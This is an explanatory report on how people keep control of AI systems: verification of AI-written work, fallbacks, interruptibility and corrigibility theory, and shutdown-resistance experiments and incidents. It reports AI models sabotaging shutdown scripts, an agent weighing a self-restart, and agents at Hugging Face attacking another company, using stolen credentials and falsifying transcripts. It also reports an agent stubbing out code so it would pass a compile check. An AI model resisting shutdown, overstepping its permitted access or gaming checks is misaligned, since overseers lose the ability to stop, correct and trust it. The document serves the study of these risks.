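Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. Bun had recurring memory errors, many of which another language, Rust, would have caught before the program ran. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He says the team would never have given up a year of other improvements for this, so the alternative was to keep fixing the errors one by one.

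Sumner had an interest in a good result, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the translation works. He examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that Anthropic was already shipping it with the Rust version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed.

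If the agents had become unavailable partway through, nobody could have finished translating Bun from Zig to Rust on a similar schedule. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days. None of the translated code worked yet, and soon afterwards Sumner had a list of about 16,000 errors that kept it from being built into a working program. But the Zig version still existed, so he could have discarded the translation without Bun's users noticing. Abandoning the task is a good fallback in such cases, as long as the old system keeps running.

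Sumner also made it easier for people to take over later by having Claude translate the code almost mechanically. The Rust code kept the same structure, so anyone who understood the Zig version could follow it. Redesigning the code might have produced more natural Rust, but it would have left the team with half a million lines that none of its members knew.

For some work, people have no method to fall back on, even a slow one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include what OpenAI presents as a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. If the model had stopped partway through that proof, mathematicians could have kept working on the problem, as they had for decades, but they had no established method for solving it.

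That would have been disappointing but harmless, because nothing depended on having the proof by a certain date. The lack of a manual baseline is dangerous when people rely on the work continuing. If a company used AI to find and repair security holes faster than any human team could, and attackers used AI to exploit them just as fast, the company could not simply stop and wait.

### Checking what nobody could have produced

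People can sometimes check work they could not have done. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 may have to try 24 primes to find one that divides it, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication.

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument against fixed rules of logic. A mathematician can then accept that the conclusion follows without knowing how to find the proof or trusting the model that found it. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Someone would have to read those results, and a referee who spent one week on each of 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years.

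Sumner had a similar problem with reading. The change to Bun added 1,009,272 lines, and at an illustrative 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 50 working weeks to read them once. He read a lot of the code, but relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These were written in a separate language, TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version exactly as they had tested the Zig one. On one type of computer, they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test had passed on all platforms, and he made sure the tests were really running.

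Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because Claude put a necessary instruction inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked in the developers' version but failed in the version users received. Another came from a temporary value that Claude never replaced, which reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded that limit, although no test had. Nineteen faults are few for a change this large, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 old ones, but every test in the suite had passed despite the 19 faults.

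A Lean proof has a different weakness. Lean checks the proof against a formal statement that someone wrote, and a person still has to make sure that statement is the intended theorem. If the formal statement covers only positive numbers but the theorem is about all numbers, Lean will accept a proof of the narrower statement. Comparing the two statements is much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

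An agent may also satisfy a check without doing the work. Early in the Bun project, Sumner asked Claude for code that would compile, meaning code the computer could turn into a program. Claude replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile. Sumner noticed because he was reading the output, and changed the instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were likewise looking for ways to pass an evaluation. A test suite is therefore safer when the agent can't edit it, and safer still when it includes tests the agent hasn't seen.

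Sumner also had separate copies of Claude review the code. Each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the change was wrong. These reviews caught serious mistakes before they reached users. But the same model wrote and reviewed the code, so a shared misconception could get past both writer and reviewer, much as one broken sensor can disable two protections that depend on it.

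A lot of work is hardly easier to check than to do. A doctor can look at each growth the colonoscopy system highlights and decide whether it's an adenoma. But to find out whether the system has missed one, the doctor has to search the rest of the bowel, which is the skill that may be fading. Similarly, an overseer can look up the cases cited in an agent's legal brief, but needs to know the law to notice an argument the agent left out.

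Checking also tends to come after the work, when it may be too late. An overseer can reject a faulty proof with no harm done, but rejecting a payment that an agent has already sent may not bring the money back. Even when the overseer rejects bad work in time, someone or something still has to redo it or go without it.

### Falling back to an older model

If people can no longer do the work, a company might fall back on another AI, such as the previous model, which did the work acceptably last year. That model doesn't lose its skill through lack of practice, and it works about as fast as the new one. Google's cooling plants have a simpler automated fallback, returning to ordinary control rules when an operator turns the AI off.

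Hydro did something similar at Magnor. The attack had cut the staff off from the software that ran their production line, so a colleague at a similar plant in Denmark sent them a copy on a flash drive, and Magnor's electrician worked out how to install it. BloombergQuint reports that it ran well enough, though everything was in Danish. This worked because the Danish plant had escaped the attack, so its copy didn't have the same fault.

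AI companies have already gone back to earlier models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. Users needed no special skill for the switch because they could keep using ChatGPT as before.

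The older version also flattered users, though less. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, showed that five AI assistants, including the original GPT-4, tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The paper traced this partly to training on human preferences, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's rollback removed the changes that had made the flattery worse, but the older version had still been trained by the same general method.

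Shared faults can make a fallback much less reliable. Suppose a new model and its predecessor, kept as a fallback, each fail on one task in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one task in a hundred. If the predecessor also fails on half of the tasks the new model fails, both will fail on one in twenty, so the fallback is five times as likely to fail when it is needed.

AISI's results suggest that whether another model can take over depends on the fault. In its simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope supply-chain attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never did. That would have been a good reason for someone worried about such attacks to go back to GPT-5.5, even if its better record came partly from being less capable. But every model in AISI's July tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, so going back to one of those would not have eliminated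 cheating. A model from another company may share fewer faults, though similar training methods could still produce similar ones.

The older model also inherits whatever the newer one left behind, such as the keys that OpenAI's later agents found after the Hugging Face attack. A company that switches models mid-task therefore also needs to restore the files and replace the passwords.

An older model is most useful for work it has already done successfully, and may be no help with work that only the newest model can do. When Sumner started the Bun translation, he did not expect even the new Claude model to manage it, so he had little reason to think an older one could finish it.

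The older model also has to remain available, and that is often up to the developer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained. A business that relies on a developer's servers can't count on the developer to restore a model it has removed. A business that runs a model on its own computers can keep the old copy for as long as it likes, but it still has to test that copy from time to time with the files, tools and instructions its staff use now.

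## When an optimizer has a reason to resist being taken over

A fallback is useful only if it can take over from the system it replaces. Plant engineers rarely worry about this because an ordinary controller has no means of resisting. An optimizer, a system that searches for whatever scores best on some measure, may have both the means and a reason to resist.

### Why an ordinary controller is indifferent

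Most plant controllers use PID control. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which put the share at 97%. A PID controller adds up three terms. One depends on the present error (the gap between the reading and its target), one on the errors accumulated so far, and one on where the error seems to be heading. Many controllers leave out the last term, and a heater without it might follow this rule:

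heater power (%) = 2 × error + 0.5 × accumulated error

The error is measured in degrees and the accumulated error in degree-minutes, so a liquid that stays 10 degrees too cold for 3 minutes adds 30 degree-minutes to the accumulated error. Suppose the target is 60°C and the heater needs 40% power to hold the liquid there. Once the liquid is steady at 60°C, the error is zero and the accumulated error has settled at 80 degree-minutes.

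The formula has no term for the operator, the switch to manual or the controller's own future. An operator reaching for the switch changes neither of the formula's two terms, so the heater's power stays the same. This is the simplest form of indifference to takeover, which is the sixth check.

For a system with a less transparent rule, an assessor can test for indifference to a takeover by first checking whether the system receives any information that one is coming. If it does, the assessor can make a takeover more likely, change nothing else, and see whether the system behaves differently. A stricter test is whether the system will accept a worse result on its task to make a takeover less likely or more likely, since a system that provokes its overseer into stopping it isn't indifferent either.

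### Indifferent controllers can still do harm

Suppose the operator switches the heater to manual and lowers its power to 30%, which keeps the liquid at 50°C for 20 minutes while a colleague repairs a pump. The controller no longer moves the heater, but it keeps calculating. Each minute adds 10 degree-minutes, so the accumulated error climbs from 80 to 280 and the formula gives 20 + 140 = 160%. When the operator switches back to automatic, the heater jumps from 30% to full power.

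It also stays high for too long, because the accumulated error falls only while the liquid is too hot. Removing the extra 200 degree-minutes would take 20 minutes at 70°C, or 40 minutes at 65°C.

Engineers call this integral windup. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* give other causes, such as a stuck valve or a target of 120°C for a heater that can only reach 100°C. Capping the calculated power at 100% helps, but this heater would still jump from 30% to 100%. Bumpless transfer is a better fix. While the operator is in charge, the controller keeps resetting its accumulated error so that its output matches the operator's setting. Here it would hold the accumulated error at 20, because 2 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. When automatic control resumes, the heater starts at 30%, and its power rises by about 5 percentage points a minute at first.

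Bumpless transfer is a standard feature. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes it for the company's industrial controllers, and MathWorks, which makes engineering software, tells users of its simulated controller to turn on the equivalent setting.

The wound-up controller's internal state was out of date because the operator had been running the plant, but the controller never resisted the operator. An AI agent's information can also be out of date if a person pauses it, changes some files by hand and resumes it without telling it about the changes. Handing work back therefore needs a separate check, even for a system that is easy to stop.

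### Controllers that go on learning

Repeated takeovers don't change the heater's formula, but they may change the rule of a controller that keeps adjusting it to earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes.

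The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the robot learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the job. By the same process, a robot that could reach its stop button might learn to disable it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias, so that it eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They found that whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one detail of how it learns. They compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every step, both methods revise the estimate using the reward just received plus the value of what comes next. To work out that value, Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action available, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it.

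The proof that Sarsa fails uses the following example, with two workstations added here to make it concrete. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. A robot at station 1 can stay there and earn 0.9 a step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in total. It can also take a job that earns 1 and leads to station 2, where the next job also earns 1. Always choosing these jobs is worth 2, so the robot should take the job.

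Now suppose that half the time a person interrupts the robot at station 2 and makes it idle for a step, which earns no reward. Q-learning still values going to station 2 at 1 plus half of 2, which is 2. Sarsa computes the same value when nobody interrupts. After an interruption, it uses the value of the idle step instead, which is at most 1, so the result is at most 1.5. Sarsa's average is therefore at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying at station 1, so a robot using Sarsa learns to stay at station 1, where nobody interrupts it.

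The repair is small. When a person forces an action, the modified Sarsa learns from the action it would otherwise have chosen.

Q-learning's guarantee holds only if the number of situations is finite, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and it keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions could prevent it from trying every action, so at first the agent must ignore some presses of the button. Orseau and Armstrong let the share of ignored presses shrink as learning continues. Under one of their schedules, with its constant at the maximum, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Engineers could lower that share by choosing a smaller constant, but the solvent tank's switch failed only once in a hundred demands, and a stop button designed to have no effect on some presses would be hard to justify in a plant.

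Designers can keep a controller from learning to resist takeovers by training it and fixing its rule before letting people interrupt it in operation. A frozen controller learns nothing from a takeover, so there is no need to ignore any presses of the interrupt button. But freezing also preserves what the controller has already learned, which may include avoiding interruptions if they reduced its reward during training.

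Safe interruptibility also doesn't give an agent a reason to prepare its work for whoever takes over. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should expect the interruption and put its tasks in order beforehand, but an agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

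### Systems that plan

A frozen system that plans can still have a reason to resist a takeover, because it can predict how a takeover would set back its goal without ever having experienced one. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing chess, so it will act to prevent that.

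An optimizer can have a reason to resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose an agent's only objective is to process as many invoices as possible by evening. It expects to finish 200 if it isn't stopped, but there is a 30% chance that its overseer will stop it at noon, when it has finished 100. If it leaves the overseer alone, it can expect to finish 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. If it blocks the overseer, and doing so takes as long as processing five invoices, it can expect to finish 195. An agent that picks the option with the larger number will block the overseer.

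This calculation applies only to an agent that takes the overseer into account when planning, can act to block the overseer, and has an objective that counts invoices processed after noon. The heater meets none of these conditions. An agent that can't reach the stop mechanism can't block the overseer, so its planning won't lead it to act against the overseer.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that doesn't resist correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Corrigibility requires more than indifference, because an indifferent agent might neither fix a broken stop button nor report it.

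They then tried to write an objective that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if it carries on working. If shutting down after a press scores 60, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If shutting down scores 140, the agent has a reason to make someone press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. The score for shutting down has to keep matching the score for carrying on, even as the agent's expected score changes.

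A technique called utility indifference compensates an agent when someone presses its shutdown button. The agent receives the score it would have expected had nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any expected score just to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button. But they found two serious faults in the technique.

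The agent will also give up nothing to keep the button working. If it writes software to run construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight delay to make the machines obey a stop command, because it expects the same score whether they obey or not. Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* lists preserving the button as one of the technique's aims, so the version that Soares and colleagues analysed fails on this point.

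The other fault is that the compensation can give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails, so an agent that only watches expects 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press is 10. With the arm, the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought calculating the compensation differently might fix this, but they considered the first fault harder to fix.

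They also found "shut down" hard to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Abandoning its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first may require it to keep running for days. Designers of a process plant settle these questions in advance when they specify its shutdown sequence.

### Objections to the argument

A chess program searches through chess moves, so its search doesn't cover being unplugged. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, similarly objects that a program's goals mean nothing outside the search space its makers defined. This is correct for an ordinary chess program, and Soares and colleagues agree that it's easy to make simple agents shut down. They expect trouble only from an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating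 its programmers. An agent with a terminal can at least take actions of that kind. The objection is therefore a good reason to look at what a particular system can do, but it doesn't show that no system will resist.

Staying in operation doesn't serve every goal, either. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangerous behaviour Omohundro predicted and could reveal dangerous abilities early. Like the agent with a score of 140, such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but they argue that designers can overcome this.

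Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent that learns to act almost optimally in any environment with fixed, computable rules can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance. Omohundro had also allowed that designers could counteract the drives he described. Researchers still dispute how hard that is and whether AI systems pursue goals in the way his argument assumes.

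### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) suggests giving a machine a positive reason to accept a takeover. The paper describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot estimates that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always knows which case is true allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should wait, even though the action is probably good by its estimate, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

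Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

The same calculation for more confident robots gives much stricter limits:

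| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

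The example is sensible for a toddler but worrying for superhuman systems. As a system becomes more capable, it has better reason to be confident, while its overseer makes more mistakes because the work is harder to judge. Both changes reduce the value of deferring. If the system's confidence is justified, people lose little when it goes ahead. But the system relies on its own estimates of both error rates. If it is wrong 20% of the time but believes it is wrong only 1% of the time, it will bypass a human who is wrong 5% of the time. People need an off switch most when a system is overconfident like this.

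Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that doubts more than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Criticisms of the game

In their calculations with an imperfect human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on just five statistics. This result is more general, but the robot still has to estimate how often the human is wrong.

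Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper problem the year before. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI is uncertain about its goal, as the off-switch game recommends, but it might still investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. It can learn which drug pleases people, but nothing it learns will correct the instruction to maximise satisfaction. In the off-switch game, the robot has to be right about what it means when a human presses the switch.

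Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has a single round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what people want another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. As it learns, it also loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a related criticism, "the problem of fully updated deference," but the paper itself studies what happens when the players can't see everything that matters. An overseer who reasons perfectly but hasn't seen an important file can still stop a good action or allow a bad one, and to the robot this may look much like a high value of *e*.

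### What language-model agents resemble

A language model's training is usually finished before anyone uses it as an agent, so stopping the agent halfway through a task doesn't change the model. But unlike the heater, the model takes text as input, and that text can include an email about replacing the agent or a note from its overseer. Some agents also keep notes between tasks, so a record of one interruption can influence the next task without further training.

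Interruptions may also affect the training of the model's successor. If training runs that people stop tend to score badly, training could favour behaviour that avoids being stopped, as it did for the warehouse robot. Q-learning's guarantee is of little help here, because an agent on the open internet hardly ever meets the same situation twice. Developers also commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

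Language-model agents also partly resemble the planners. They can make multi-step plans, read about a coming shutdown and, with broad enough tools, interfere with it. It is much less clear that they have a stable objective that depends on what happens after the shutdown. Nobody writes such an objective into a language model, and its behaviour comes from training on text and many kinds of task. Omohundro's argument is therefore a reason to look for resistance, but not a basis for predicting how often it occurs.

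The off-switch game fits less well. The robot in the game proposes an action and waits because it has calculated that the human's answer is worth having. An agent that asks permission, as GPT-6 Astra often did in AISI's tests, may instead do so because training rewarded asking. If so, it might keep asking an overseer who is often wrong, which the robot would not do, or stop asking when its instructions are reworded.

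An engineer can confirm from one line of arithmetic that the heater is indifferent to being taken over, but nobody can yet do that for a language model. Anyone applying the sixth check to an agent therefore has to rely on experiments and keep the stop mechanism out of the agent's reach.

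## What tests and incidents show about stopping AI systems

Much of the public evidence on whether AI systems let people stop them goes back to one simple experiment. Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, described it in July 2025 in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade gave each model a computer and a set of easy maths problems, which the model fetched one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the computer was about to shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

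Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down." Three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the orders conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish the problems. Palisade therefore added an order to allow the shutdown even if the problems were unfinished. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests. Resistance also rose when Palisade moved the order from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions, which OpenAI trains its models to put first. Palisade had no explanation for the increase.

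Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested 13 models. Ukrainian News' *Grok is the most stubborn* reports that eight of them prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when they had not been ordered to allow it, and six did so even when they had. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs without the order. With the order, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that the order took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%, which is low but still twice the failure rate of the solvent tank's independent switch.

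Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these results. The models were given a single harmless task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, so he thinks the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. His objection seems right for existential risk, which is his subject. But an overseer has a narrower concern, whether one particular agent will stop, and a fault in one model out of thirteen matters a good deal to anyone using that model.

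### Google DeepMind's reply

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They defined compliance more strictly than Palisade did. After the warning, the model had to fetch the next problem at once, which would trigger the shutdown. Looking around the computer first counted as a failure, even if the model then let the shutdown happen. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

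| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown if a warning comes | 84% |
| Instructions say the shutdown has priority, and to keep fetching problems | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

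The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance order, its reasoning included statements that it had to complete its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

The step from 84% to 100% involved two clarifications. Rajamanoharan and Nanda set the priority and also told the model how to comply. They added the second clarification because some of the "failures" had been attempts to obey, in which the model treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

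A thousand runs without a failure also don't rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one in twenty tests of that size would still have no failures. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

Palisade argues in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* that stricter wording reduces resistance but often doesn't eliminate it, and that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's strict wording in their own setup and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. The two groups disagree less than the coverage suggests, because Palisade said in the discussion under its first post that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation for what it had seen.

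Palisade's point about real use is strong. Even AISI's instructions left out how agents could use the open internet, and someone who types two sentences to a coding agent is unlikely to say what should happen if a shutdown interrupts the work.

A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a different objection, that a model may well notice that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. Its obedience then doesn't show that it lacks this reasoning, and nobody can write an order against every harmful action that might help with a task. Another commenter replied that reasoning about one interrupted task is much narrower than a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of one. Both points can be true, and neither would reassure an overseer whose instructions are vague.

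### Newer models

In October 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI ran a similar maths experiment on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39% of runs when it was only warned, and in 2.56% when it was explicitly ordered to allow the shutdown. One run in 39 is 2.56%, so the second figure may be based on few runs. Palisade and Google DeepMind had found the same pattern the year before in a model from another company.

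Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and judged this version safer than the company's earlier models and better at obeying explicit orders to allow a shutdown. But in a separate long task, the model freed memory by stopping a program that another agent was running. Its instructions clearly told it to leave that program alone, so ambiguity doesn't explain what it did.

A shutdown test made of maths problems with a shutdown script attached looks rather like a test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) instead builds shutdown tests from records of agents doing other work, including logs from real software developers. It applies them to seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One reason agents gave for not complying was that the task took priority.

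*ShutdownMod* also points out that an agent may mistake a request to stop for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted to manipulate it. This is a legitimate reason to disobey, because if an agent obeyed every message telling it to stop, anyone who could send it text could halt its work. A plant's stop button doesn't have this problem because an outsider can't press it by sending a message.

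OpenAI disclosed an unplanned case in October 2026. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

A good colleague would do most of this, but Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible robot would have no reason to prepare this way. The researcher supplied the key, and carrying out one discarded plan would have turned the helpful handover into an escape. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behavior misaligned, but said that a model which thinks about shutdowns and prepares for them could make other incidents more serious.

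### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

Records from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show how far agents will pursue a task after recognising that they have gone out of bounds, although these agents were not taking a shutdown test. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that they were trying to steal solutions to their evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that graded their work.

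An estimated 30 to 40% of the evaluation's tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve by the required method. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found how to produce the right answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly, so they attacked another company to get around this check. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

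Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI system classified the agents' motives, of which each agent could have several, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and over 90% of those already active on their message board joined anyway. One declined because it considered the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, one of them vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

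At least 96 of about 1,300 agents falsified transcripts, also with the scorer in mind. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the worst cases they found was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. The motive makes little difference to an overseer, because a transcript falsified to fool a program will also mislead a person.

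The investigators list substantial limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information and set the dates they examined. They could not run the main model involved. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They might also have missed subtler falsification.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning every leading coordinator of the attack had stopped too. The attack then faded. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, although they don't know which. If they are right, the most effective interruption of the episode worked without warning the agents or needing their cooperation.

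### Four explanations

A model may prevent a shutdown because its instructions are unclear or because it is persisting at its task. It may also be imitating its training text, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, or it may have a goal of staying in operation. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Resistance should stop when | Evidence against it |
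|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | The model knows which order comes first and how to obey it | The model resists a clear order |
| Persistence at a task | The task is over, or stopping counts as success | The model resists with no task at stake |
| Imitation of training text | Developers retrain the model without such stories | The retrained model resists just as often |
| A goal of staying in operation | The model expects to start again soon | The model accepts a permanent shutdown that it believes is real |

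Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in nearly every model, so the first explanation must account for much of it. It fits Grok 4 less well, because Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs even after Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown at the expense of its task.

Persistence explains more of the evidence. Models complied with shutdown once they had submitted their answers, and they often justified sabotage by saying they needed to finish. A commenter under Palisade's post suggested that these models act as if an unseen grader were marking them, as one does in training. The commenter told two OpenAI models that after a shutdown notice they would earn points for allowing the shutdown and not for solving the problems. Under these instructions, warning the models that they would never run again did not appreciably increase resistance. The suggestion also fits the agents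 at Hugging Face well, which worried for days about a check they imagined a grader would make.

Some results fit imitation better than persistence. In Palisade's tests, o3 resisted less when the order referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself," although the same computer would shut down either way. Another commenter thought that "allow yourself to be shut down" rarely appears outside stories of rogue AI. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents the task of shutting down another agent. According to *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and one called it attempted murder. Agents persisting in their task would have carried out the shutdown.

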